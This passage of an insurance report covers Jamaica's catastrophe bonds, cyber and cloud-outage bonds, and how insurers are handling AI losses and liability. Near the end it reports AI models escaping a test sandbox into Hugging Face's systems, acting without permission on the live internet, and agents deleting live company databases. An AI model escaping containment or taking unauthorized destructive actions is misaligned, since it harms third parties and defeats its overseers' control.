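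Meenan defends the trigger. Beryl cost Jamaica about $200 million, or 1.1% of GDP, making it roughly the fifth most costly storm in 25 years relative to the economy. Storms that costly come about once every five years, but Jamaica had bought the bond for losses expected about once every 43 years. Jamaica's Ministry of Finance's *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments* described the bond as protection against a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane making landfall. The government's own costs were between $85 million and $200 million, and it had enough money from other sources to cover them, including a $207 million credit line that it apparently never drew on.

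This account of what Jamaica had bought is convincing, and it also reveals a weakness in the grid that the critics missed. By Meenan's figures, a track 15 kilometres away would have released $45 million. Unless that shift had made the storm several times more destructive, the bond would have paid for a much more ordinary loss than it was meant to cover.

### Melissa and the full payout

Hurricane Melissa made landfall in south-western Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 185 miles an hour and a central pressure of 892 millibars, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). It was among the most powerful Atlantic landfalls on record. *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (Bello, Hori and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 45 deaths and estimated the total cost at $12.23 billion, more than four times that of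 the previous record, Hurricane Gilbert in 1988. An earlier World Bank estimate (2025) put physical damage alone at $8.8 billion, or 41% of Jamaica's GDP.

CCRIF acted first, announcing a $70.8 million payout under Jamaica's wind and storm surge policy three days after landfall. It paid $8 million of that on 3 November, according to CCRIF (2025), and promised the rest by 13 November. It also added $21.1 million under the rainfall policy, which takes a few days longer to assess.

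Nine days after landfall, AIR confirmed that Melissa had met the conditions for the full $150 million payout, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). Jamaica had the money by December (You, *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*). By then the government had paid roughly $16 million in premiums on the bond, covering about a year and a half.

The World Bank argues that the cover spared Jamaica from rushing into new borrowing. Public debt in small states rises on average by about 6% of GDP in the three years after a major disaster. The Bank arranged the bond, so it has an interest in the bond looking successful, and it concedes that it's too early to judge the effect on Jamaica's debt. Still, Jamaica did much better than Grenada did after Hurricane Ivan in 2004.

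### The same storms under two triggers

| | Beryl, July 2024 | Melissa, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Central pressure near or over Jamaica | 959 millibars | 892 millibars |
| Estimated total cost | $200 million | $12.23 billion |
| CCRIF, wind and storm surge | $16.3 million | $70.8 million |
| CCRIF, rainfall | $10.3 million | $21.1 million |
| Catastrophe bond | nothing | $150 million |
| All payouts as a share of total cost | 13% | 2% |

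The CCRIF figures for Beryl come from Wells (2024), *Jamaica to receive additional $10.3m from CCRIF after excess rainfall policy triggered*. Meenan gives a slightly higher total of $26.9 million.

The 2% figure understates how much of the Jamaican government's own costs the payouts covered, because households and businesses bore most of the damage. Bello and colleagues attribute about $2.5 billion of Melissa's cost to the public sector, more than half of it damage to forests and other natural assets. Excluding that damage, the public cost was about $1.2 billion, and the payouts covered a fifth of it.

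CCRIF paid for Beryl because its model estimates damage wherever the wind reaches, so a hurricane can cause a large modelled loss on the south coast even if its centre stays at sea. The bond's formula uses only the position and pressure of the centre, so a storm's width doesn't affect the payout.

The two triggers also respond differently to small changes in a storm. If Beryl had passed slightly closer, CCRIF's payout would have risen a little along with its modelled loss, while the bond's payout would have jumped from nothing to $45 million. The bond's payout climbs steeply from there, and a storm as strong as Melissa triggers it in full. Melissa cost about 60 times as much as Beryl, but CCRIF's wind payout was only about four times as large, probably because Jamaica had insured only part of a limited layer of loss.

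The grid is crude, but it needs no database of buildings, so an outdated list of assets can't cause errors in the calculation. Someone still has to set the thresholds, however, and could base them on mistaken assumptions about damage.

Neither trigger measures what a disaster costs the treasury. Hurricane Dean cost Jamaica 2.6% of GDP in 2007, and the government bore 19% of that. Nicole, a much weaker but very wet storm, cost 1.8% of GDP in 2010, and the government bore 95%. Relative to GDP, Nicole therefore cost the government more than three times as much as Dean, although Dean would rank as the worse storm under any trigger based on pressure. The bond would never pay for a storm like Nicole. Jamaica now relies on its CCRIF rainfall policy for protection against that kind of loss.

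### What the third bond costs

In spring 2026, Jamaica sought $150 million from investors to replace the bond that Melissa had used up. Investors offered more, and on 18 May the World Bank priced a $200 million bond that covers four hurricane seasons and runs until May 2030 (World Bank, 2026). Any hurricane with a central pressure of 900 millibars or less could trigger the full payout by entering any box, according to Artemis' *Jamaica returns for new $150m World Bank cat bond*.

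| | 2021 bond | 2024 bond | 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | $185 million | $150 million | $200 million |
| Who pays the premium | Donors | Jamaica | Jamaica |
| Yearly chance of any payout | 2.37% | 2.34% | 3.86% |
| Expected loss | 1.52% | 1.5% | 2.48% |
| Risk margin | 4.4% | 7.0% | 6.75% |
| Pricing multiple | 2.9 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Number of investors | 21 | 15 | 25 |

The new bond should pay something in about one year in 26 (a 3.86% annual chance) and pay in full in about one year in 93 (1.08%). Over four years, the chance of any payout is about 15%. When the bond does pay, it should release an average of 64% of the principal, or about $128 million.

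The expected loss is 2.48% of $200 million, or about $5 million a year. Jamaica pays 6.75%, or $13.5 million a year, which is a pricing multiple of 2.7. On average, Jamaica will pay $8.5 million more each year than it gets back. This may be worth it for a government that would otherwise have to raise the money in the weeks after a catastrophe. Catastrophe bonds would be a poor way to pay for storms like Beryl, which are frequent enough to cover from a reserve fund.

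The second bond cost 59% more than the first for each dollar of cover, though their modelled risk was almost the same, because catastrophe bond prices in general had risen in the three years between them. The average multiple on new bonds reached 4.82 in the second quarter of 2023, a record for a second quarter, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 2.29. The average was 2.47 for bonds that, like Jamaica's, paid margins of 5–7%, and Jamaica paid about a tenth more than that.

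Jamaica's third bond is estimated to pay out more often than its second. Jamaica may have bought cover that starts at less severe storms, but the two estimates also come from different risk models, one from AIR and one from Moody's RMS, and Artemis cautions against a simple comparison. Part of the increase could therefore come from the change of model.

### Why investors came back

Investors had lost everything they put into the 2024 bond, and seven months after Melissa, 25 of them bought its replacement.

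Catastrophe bonds attract investors because hurricanes have little to do with financial markets, and few are large enough to cause a recession. A pension fund that holds shares and company bonds can therefore add some catastrophe bonds and expect them to keep paying interest when its other investments fall. The proposed AI catastrophe bonds may not have this advantage, since a serious AI failure could also bring down share prices.

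Specialist funds that invest almost entirely in insurance risk bought 69% of the 2026 bond. Their main risk is that a single disaster hits many of their bonds at once. About 81% of the money raised by new catastrophe bonds in the second quarter of 2026 covered only US disasters, and much of that was for hurricanes. A Jamaican bond spreads some of a fund's risk outside the US, although one storm could still hit both Jamaica and Florida.

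The loss was also small for the market. Investors held $61.3 billion of catastrophe bonds at the end of 2025, so the $150 million paid to Jamaica was about a quarter of one percent of the total. A fund that held a proportional share of every bond would have earned back its part of the loss in about two weeks at a typical margin of 7% a year.

Melissa also gave investors little reason to distrust the contract, because the storm far exceeded the thresholds and the payout followed rules they had read before buying. For this reason, the rating agency Fitch expected investors not to react badly, according to Claims Journal's *KCC Estimates Privately Insured Losses From Hurricane Melissa Will Hit $2.4 Billion* (2025). By contrast, the World Bank's pandemic bonds had paid out only after months of argument over their terms.

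Jamaica was also fortunate in its timing, because investors had plenty of money to place in 2026. Risk & Insurance's *CAT Bond Issuance Hits Record High As Reinsurance Capital Floods Market* reports the rating agency AM Best's finding that margins on new bonds fell by 0.96 percentage points in the first half of the year while the average expected loss rose by 0.3 points. By late November, the market had grown to $67.6 billion, with $22 billion of new bonds since January, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. Few of these bonds are parametric. In the second quarter, about 3% of the new money went into bonds with a purely parametric trigger, while 81% went into bonds that pay based on the sponsor's actual losses.

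Such conditions can reverse. Hurricane Ian wiped out several bonds in 2022 (Bloomberg, *Jamaica Cat Bond Headed for Full Payout, World Bank Says*, 2025), and multiples, the ratio of a bond's spread to its expected loss, peaked the following year. Jamaica then paid 4.7 times its expected loss in 2024, although its first bond had caused investors no losses.

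## Cover for cyberattacks and cloud outages, 2023 to 2026

Catastrophe bond investors began to cover computer failures in 2023. By then, global cyber insurance premiums had reached about $15 billion a year, up from less than $1.5 billion in 2013, according to *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024), a report for the Geneva Association. Cyber policies pay to restore data, investigate break-ins and replace lost income, and many also cover liability to others. They are the closest working precedent for insuring AI because thousands of firms depend on the same few suppliers, and one supplier's mistake can stop all of them on the same day.

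Because insurers worry about this accumulation risk, they pass about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, compared with 10–15% for property and liability insurance.

### Cover that pays by the hour

An ordinary cyber policy may replace income that a firm loses when a supplier's systems fail. It usually pays nothing for a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours, and the firm must then prove what it lost. The outcome of most claims depends on this proof, according to *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026).

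A parametric outage policy pays a fixed sum for each hour that a named cloud service is down, after its own waiting period and up to a limit. Suppose an online shop earns $50,000 an hour. Its ordinary policy has a 10-hour waiting period, and its parametric policy pays $40,000 an hour after the first three hours. With these invented figures, the two policies would respond as follows:

| | Shop's loss | Ordinary policy pays | Parametric policy pays |
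|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service down for 6 hours | $300,000 | nothing | $120,000 |
| Cloud service down for 16 hours | $800,000 | $300,000 | $520,000 |
| Same, but the shop switches to a backup after 1 hour | $50,000 | nothing | $520,000 |
| Shop's own software down for 16 hours | $800,000 | $300,000, if the policy covers such failures | nothing |

The third row shows why the cover gives shops a reason to take precautions. A shop that pays for a backup keeps the benefit, like the hotel that fits storm shutters. The last row is an example of basis risk. The shop loses as much as in the second row, but the cover pays nothing because no cloud service has failed.

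Parametrix, a New York company that specialises in outage cover, times outages with its own monitoring system, which checks whether cloud services are responding. By March 2025 it had recorded more than 2,600 outages, according to its *Cumulus Re Cat Bond Renews* (2025). Claims therefore don't have to depend on the cloud provider's own account of the failure. But Parametrix also arranges and sells outage cover, and its data are private, so a policyholder who disputes the length of an outage has less to check against than a government that disputes the pressure of a hurricane.

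The market for these policies is growing. Parametrix arranged $50 million of cover for one US retailer, with several insurers and reinsurers sharing the risk. In August 2026 the insurer AIG launched an outage policy developed with Parametrix (Willard 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*). AIG offers it as a supplement to ordinary cyber insurance, which suggests that it expects customers to want both.

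### Hannover Re's cloud bond

The German reinsurer Hannover Re has many clients that sell cyber insurance, so a long cloud outage could bring it claims from all of them. In March 2024 it sold the first catastrophe bond covering such an outage, a one-year private placement called Cumulus Re, worth $13.75 million. Artemis' *Hannover Re sponsors $13.75m Cumulus Re cloud outage catastrophe bond* describes the trigger as an interruption to specific services, in certain US cloud regions (groups of data centres in one area), that lasts longer than a waiting period. The waiting period was 24 hours in the first two bonds of this kind.

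Hannover Re renewed the bond at $20 million in 2025 and $35 million in 2026. The current version covers Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud in named US and European regions, according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026). The regions are grouped into three tiers by how much loss an outage could cause, and each tier has its own payout formula. Investors paid 93 cents for each dollar of the 2026 notes, according to Artemis' *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond at $35m*. They will get the full dollar back in April 2027 unless a qualifying outage occurs.

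Parametrix built the risk model and also decides whether an outage has triggered the bond. AIR Worldwide had the same two roles in Jamaica's first bonds, but anyone could repeat its calculation from public storm data.

The long waiting period leaves a gap in Hannover Re's cover. Its clients start to owe money when an outage passes 8 to 12 hours, so a 20-hour outage would have cost Hannover Re money, but the first two bonds would have paid it nothing. The bond covers only the rarest outages, much as Jamaica's bond covers only the worst hurricanes.

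### Bonds that pay on claims

Most of the money in cyber bonds is in non-parametric ones. The London insurer Beazley sold the first cyber bond in January 2023, and four other companies followed. This table leaves out private reinsurance deals that were not bonds.

| Sponsor | Sold | Size | What determines the payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beazley | 2023, in three parts | $81.5 million | Beazley's claims from one event |
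| AXIS | November 2023 | $75 million | AXIS's claims from one event |
| Chubb | December 2023 | $150 million | Chubb's claims from one event |
| Beazley | December 2023 | $140 million | Beazley's claims from one event |
| Swiss Re | December 2023 | $50 million | The whole industry's losses from one event |
| Hannover Re | March 2024 | $13.75 million | Length of a cloud outage |
| Beazley | May and September 2024 | $160 million and $210 million | Beazley's claims from one event |
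| Hannover Re | March 2025 | $20 million | Length of a cloud outage |
| Beazley | late 2025 | $300 million | Beazley's claims from one event |
| Chubb | late 2025 | $150 million | Chubb's total claims from several events |
| Hannover Re | March 2026 | $35 million | Length of a cloud outage |

Beazley's claims-based bond of December 2023 starts to pay when a single event costs Beazley more than $500 million, and it covers a share of the loss up to $800 million, according to Artemis. An event that cost Beazley $650 million would therefore release half the principal. The modellers put the chance of any payout at 1.71% a year and the expected loss at 1.26%. Beazley first offered investors a spread of 12–13%, roughly ten times the expected loss.

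The price has fallen since. The three parts of Beazley's $300 million bond have expected losses of 0.82%, 1.31% and 2.05% and pay spreads of 7%, 9% and 10.5%, according to Artemis' *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far*. Beazley pays about $25 million a year for cover expected to pay out about $3.7 million a year on average, a pricing multiple of 6.8. The average multiple for bonds that cover property against natural disasters was 2.97 in 2025, according to the rating agency AM Best, quoted in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*.

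Part of the difference is probably a charge for novelty, which should fade. AM Best also credits Beazley and Chubb with explaining their business to investors. But investors may doubt the modelled expected loss. If the true expected loss were twice as high, Beazley's multiple would be 3.4, not far above the average for property.

### CrowdStrike and the outages since

On 19 July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded airlines. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The average loss was $44 million per company, with industry averages ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines, according to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024).

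Insurance covered only an estimated 10–20% of that loss. Many of these companies had large deductibles, and their policy limits were low compared with what an outage could cost.

The modelling firm CyberCube put insured losses worldwide from the CrowdStrike outage at $400 million to $1.5 billion. It said the outage might be the largest single cyber insurance loss so far, but was far smaller than the losses leading insurers hold capital against (Insurance Journal, *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says*, 2024). Beazley's bond would have paid only if Beazley alone had borne at least a third of the highest estimate. Pain judged the losses too small to trigger any of the cyber bonds. The cloud bond did not pay either, because its trigger measures the availability of cloud regions and the fault lay in software on customers' machines. As with Saint Lucia's rain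 in 2010, the contract did not cover the cause of the loss.

Some investors had not realised that an accident, not just an attack, could trigger their bonds, which suggests the contracts were unclear. The misunderstanding cost nothing only because the losses were small.

| | Length | Estimates of insured loss | Bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | several days | $400 million to $1.5 billion | no payout |
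| AWS outage, October 2025 | 15–16 hours | $38 million to $581 million | no payout |
| Microsoft 365 outage, November 2026 | 23 hours 50 minutes | minimal to $1 billion | no payout expected |

The AWS outage outlasted most policies' waiting periods, and CyberCube called it a potentially moderate event for insurers. CyberCube expected an insured loss of about $40 million, near the bottom of its range, according to Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025). The total cost may have been in the billions. Parametrix said the outage was too small to count as a catastrophe. The outage ended at least eight hours before the cloud bond's waiting period would have expired.

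In November 2026 a defective fix to Microsoft's network gateway servers cut most users off from their email for almost a day. The outage ended ten minutes short of the 24-hour waiting period in Hannover Re's first two bonds. Those bonds covered cloud regions, however, and probably would not have counted an email service. *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reports that the bond investor Euler ILS expected insured losses of $100 million to $1 billion, well below the level at which the claims-based bonds pay.

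No cyber bond has yet faced an event large enough to show whether it would pay smoothly. The hourly policies have a clearer use because their shorter waiting periods can cover the early part of an outage, which ordinary policies exclude. A trigger based on hours of downtime would suit an AI model that goes offline, but not one that stays online and gives wrong answers.

### Modelling a catastrophe that has not happened

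Cyber modellers rely on scenarios because they have about a decade of useful data, with no true catastrophe in it, whereas hurricane modellers have well over a century of storm records. Cyber modellers list possible events, such as ransomware that spreads across many firms or the failure of a cloud region. Experts use data from smaller incidents to estimate how often each event would happen and how severe it would be. The modellers then apply each event to an insurer's policies and add up the claims.

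Suppose 3,000 of an insurer's customers depend on one cloud region, and each loses $20,000 an hour when the region fails. Each policy has an 8-hour waiting period and a $1 million limit.

| Length of outage | Claim per customer | Total claims |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $80,000 | $240 million |
| 24 hours | $320,000 | $960 million |
| 48 hours | $800,000 | $2.4 billion |
| 96 hours | $1 million (the limit) | $3 billion |

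Doubling the outage from 12 to 24 hours quadruples the claims. The expected loss also depends on how likely each outage is. If one expert expects a 24-hour failure every 50 years and another every 200, their expected losses from that event will differ by a factor of four, and the outage record is too short to show who is right.

The insurer must also know which customers depend on which supplier. *Cyber's next phase starts here*, by the reinsurance broker Howden Re, says that more than 60% of companies with revenue above $5 billion use Amazon's main computing service, and roughly a quarter use the leading AI model providers. An insurer can spread its risk by choosing customers that use different technology, much as the Caribbean pool could by adding distant countries. After the CrowdStrike outage, Parametrix noted that software firms had suffered less than other sectors because many relied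 on different suppliers.

Guy Carpenter, another reinsurance broker, compared the three main models, from CyberCube, Cyence and RMS, and its staff describe the results in Pain's report. The estimates had moved closer together but still changed a lot from one version of a model to the next. In one round of updates, two modellers raised their estimates for ransomware and cloud outages, while the third deleted some of its most severe scenarios and its estimate of extreme losses fell sharply. The models differed most on companies with revenue below $5 million, because little is known about how these companies operate and each modeller fills the gaps in its own way.

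To compare cyber with other perils, Guy Carpenter divided each model's average loss in the worst 0.5% of years by its average yearly loss. These ratios varied no more between models for cyber than for earthquakes and terrorism. This is only partly reassuring, because Guy Carpenter places cyber reinsurance and benefits from confidence in the models, and its staff concede that all three models could be missing the same factor.

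Loss estimates for real outages aren't much more precise. The top of CyberCube's range for AWS was 15 times the bottom, even though the outage's length was known. For Microsoft 365, estimates ran from minimal to $700 million (Recamara, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million*). These were early figures, but the remaining uncertainty was about waiting periods, policy wording and lost income, which modellers must also estimate for hypothetical events. A parametric contract spares the seller from estimating these, but the buyer still has to judge whether the fixed payout will match its loss.

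### Why bonds supply so little of the cover

Cyber insurers worldwide had promised to pay up to $400–450 billion, according to an estimate that Pain cites. Cyber bonds totalled about $800 million at the time, so they supplied about 0.2% of the cover. The percentage is rough because the estimate comes from private conversations in the market, but the bonds' share would still be small if the estimate were several times too high.

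The bond total has hardly changed since. Several early bonds have matured, and AXIS and Swiss Re did not replace theirs. That leaves $670 million from Beazley, $150 million from Chubb and $35 million from Hannover Re. Only Hannover Re's share, about 4% of the total, is parametric.

Only one cyber bond, Hannover Re's, had come to market in 2026 by September, mainly because reinsurance was cheaper. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, a review published that month, finds that reinsurers have ample capacity and are competing on price, so insurers have little reason to pay a bond's higher margin.

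Investors are also hesitant because claims from a cyberattack can take years to settle, and their money may stay locked up until then. A parametric trigger avoids this delay, because the length of an outage is known soon after it ends, but it leaves the sponsor with basis risk. Policy wordings also vary, particularly on whether an attack by a foreign state counts as war, and many funds need their clients' permission to invest in cyber risk.

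Unlike most hurricanes, a severe cyber event could also pull down share prices by hurting many companies at once. Guy Carpenter found that past cyber events had no more lasting effect on US share prices than major hurricanes. But none of those cyber events was a catastrophe, so the finding is weak evidence about the severe events that worry investors.

### Prices in the year of AI-found flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to Trout and colleagues, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Insurers feared that faster discovery of such flaws would make claims more frequent and more severe across many customers at once. Garlick (2026) reported in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* that insurers responded by looking at policy wordings and exclusions before prices.

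Cyber insurance prices kept falling, but more slowly. Howden Re expects rates to drop 5.4% in 2026, after 8.2% in 2025. Since the start of 2024, rates have fallen by about 10% in the United States and 25% elsewhere. Reinsurance against very bad years became about 20% cheaper at the mid-2026 renewals because there had been no major cyber catastrophe for years. Competition has also led some insurers to widen their cover for failures at a customer's suppliers, which adds to the accumulation risk that reinsurers and bonds are meant to absorb.

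Attacks have not yet risen as sharply as the number of newly found flaws. Howden Re finds that attackers are exploiting a smaller share of known flaws than in the previous three years, although they are exploiting those flaws faster. S&P thinks a gradual rise in prices is more likely than a period of losses followed by a sharp correction. After such a correction, reinsurers would probably offer less cover and bonds would become more attractive.

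Insurers may be slow to notice a rise in cyber claims. Claims rose sharply through 2019 after the discovery of BlueKeep, a serious flaw in Windows, and the spread of ransomware that criminals could rent. The industry as a whole recognised the cost only when companies published their annual results in early 2020, according to CyberCube. If flaws found by AI cause a similar rise, insurers may sell another year of policies at 2026 prices before they see it in their own figures.

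## AI losses and the insurers' retreat, 2022 to 2026

An insurer may not notice a rise in AI claims, because few insurers record whether AI played a part in a loss. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in an annual survey by the German insurer Allianz, but AI does not make the top 20 in insurance claims data, according to Hinton's *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026). Insurers file many of the losses under cyber, product liability or directors' liability. Other losses leave no trace of AI, for example when an employee has used a public chatbot without telling anyone. The head of Allianz's AI claims centre calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz has a commercial interest in this view because it sells insurance, but its explanation for the low number of recorded AI claims is plausible.

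### What the public counts show

Anyone without access to insurers' files has to study AI losses through press reports and court records. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright account for much of the early harm, while businesses that only use AI, which make up most of insurance brokers' clients, barely appear. Either these businesses have suffered few losses or they have not disclosed them, and Allianz's experience suggests that at least some have kept losses quiet.

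The press covers some kinds of harm more than others. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that several of these studies draw on, has many entries for investment scams that impersonate ministers, newsreaders and Elon Musk, according to its review of winter 2025–26. A company that paid a few wrong invoices because of a chatbot would be unlikely to make the news. Atherton (2025), reviewing the 101 incident numbers added between August and October 2025, says some events surfaced late or waited to be processed, so a monthly count partly reflects the editors' workload.

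Counting incidents is easier than working out a rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found 296 deepfake incidents in the database between March 2017 and September 2025, based on 1,114 media reports. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people made in that time, so the 2026 study used the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in. This measure is reasonable for finding a trend, but no insurer could use it to set a price.

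Counts of AI lawsuits depend on which cases are included. More than 700 cases about generative AI had been filed by late 2025, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026). CSIS cites a Wolfe Research estimate of about 800 consumer lawsuits involving AI against US businesses in 2025 alone. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal court opinions, found that the harms people litigate do not match those recorded in incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, treats harms alleged in lawsuits as reported harms. This is useful for estimating an insurer's legal costs, because the insurer may have to defend a client against a false allegation, but it overstates how much harm has been proved.

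To allow for the growth of AI, Trout and colleagues divided an index of incidents and lawsuits by an index of usage, which relies on spending on AI models. The result showed the 80% fall between 2023 and 2025. They also recalculated the ratio after dropping one data series, and then two, to see how much it depended on any single source.

Such a fall could happen without AI becoming safer. Reporters may lose interest in ordinary chatbot mistakes. Much of the new spending may go to tasks whose failures stay inside the company. Lawsuits also lag behind harm, so many harms from 2025 have yet to reach a court.

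CSIS quotes the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% on the year before. Business spending on the most capable models more than quadrupled in the same year, so incidents per dollar spent fell by at least 60%. Even if that fall is real, insurers can still face more claims. An insurer that charged each customer a flat premium would have faced about 55% more incidents from the same customers.

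### Why the counts cannot set a premium

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know the expected number of claims per policy and the average cost of a claim. The public counts omit an unknown number of claims and don't include the total number of businesses at risk, so an insurer cannot use them to calculate the expected number of claims per policy.

The average loss is just as uncertain. CSIS lists four cases involving false or copied content: Air Canada's C$812 refund, a $25 million fraud, a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. They average about $409 million, or $45 million without the settlement. Four cases are far too few for a reliable average, and a longer list wouldn't give one either if a single loss could outweigh all the others.

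Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) points out that data also go out of date as AI changes and that nobody collects them in a standard way.

Knowing which AI product a customer uses doesn't help insurers much either. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that insurers should base prices on each customer's tasks and the record of what the agent did, because a mistake that is harmless in one business can ruin another. Deleting a test database does little damage, but an agent destroyed the live database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds.

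Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test AI systems before covering them and use the scores in place of missing claims data. This resembles the nuclear insurers' inspections, though a reactor changes much less between inspections than an AI model does.

### What people sue over, and what they lose

The largest known payment is Anthropic's settlement of a copyright suit over pirated books. According to the law firm Jones Walker, US courts are moving towards an approximate rule that developers have a strong defence if they trained on lawfully obtained works, but may owe damages for the copying itself if they used pirated copies. Newer suits, such as Disney's against the image generator Midjourney, concern what the models produce, which could make copyright a continuing cost for developers.

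Most deepfake losses leave the victim with nobody to sue. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Deepfakes put insurers in deep water* describes how, in early 2024, an employee of a multinational company wired $25.6 million to criminals after a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other senior managers. The company was the engineering firm Arup. The fraudsters are hard to find, and stolen money falls under a separate crime policy, which CSIS says most companies do not carry.

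The most serious claims against chatbot developers concern deaths. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, families in several cases involving minors argue that the chatbot's design made the harm foreseeable and that courts should treat the chatbot as a defective product.

Insurers are also beginning to receive claims for errors that AI systems make at work. Seven of 13 insurers that cover lawyers against professional mistakes reported more AI-related claims over the past year, according to Snape's *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*. The survey is small, but it draws on insurers' own claims, which the public counts barely capture. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) examines how to reconstruct losses from AI errors, using cases in which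 agents deleted company databases.

In the summer of 2026, AI systems also began breaking into other companies' computers during tests. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their sealed environment and spent about four days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had acted without permission on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it had no agreed way to recover its costs. According to CSIS, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI did not agree.

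Insurance may not clearly cover such a case. CSIS cites a post-mortem, written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, that advised them to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, a company whose own AI agent goes wrong may have no cover.

### Who has to pay

A US company that uses AI in its business may have to pay if it failed to take reasonable care, misled customers or broke a regulation, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. It is not generally liable without fault. The company usually can't see how the developer trained the model, but it is responsible for what the model tells its customers. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re finds that liability typically falls on the companies using AI, not on the developers.

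The law is clearer for some harms than others. Established rules against discrimination apply when software rejects a job applicant, but defamation and privacy claims require courts to decide who counts as the author of AI-generated words and whose intent matters, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. State laws from 2025 and 2026 have added rights to sue over deepfakes and discrimination by algorithms, PropertyCasualty360 reports.

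People who never signed a developer's contract are not bound by its limits on liability, so they can sue the developer directly. But they may have to prove negligence or a defect, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It counts software and AI systems as products, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show a defect, a harm and a link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect when one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

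The directive covers individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. It could help a family whose child died after using a chatbot, but not Arup, Hugging Face or a novelist. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks the reform preserves the limits that made the 1985 version largely ineffective. The EU withdrew a companion directive on AI liability in 2025, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's law.

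The strongest proposal in the United States comes from an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that are powerful enough to cause such harm.

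Developers could not pass the liability to customers by contract or argue in their defense that a model had acted on its own. If several developers contributed to the harm, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

Like the nuclear rules, the bill would hold a few companies liable without proof of fault. But its summary does not mention a cap on damages or compulsory insurance, both of which the nuclear rules include. The bill would have changed little so far, because none of the losses described above comes near its thresholds for deaths or property damage.

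### From silent cover to exclusions

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover of twenty years ago (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Trout and colleagues think most of the insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from such policies, which don't charge extra for it. They also note that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

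A policy that doesn't mention AI can also leave the policyholder without cover. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend the company against thousands of claims about social media addiction, which plaintiffs had framed as negligent design. Families suing chatbot developers also blame the design, so those developers may face the same argument from their insurers.

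In January 2026 ISO, the organisation that drafts standard US policy wordings, introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives their scope:

| Clause | Bodily injury and property damage | Defamation and other personal or advertising injury |
|---|---|---|
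| CG 40 47 | excluded | excluded |
| CG 40 48 | still covered | excluded |
| CG 35 08 | excluded, in cover for products and completed work | not affected |

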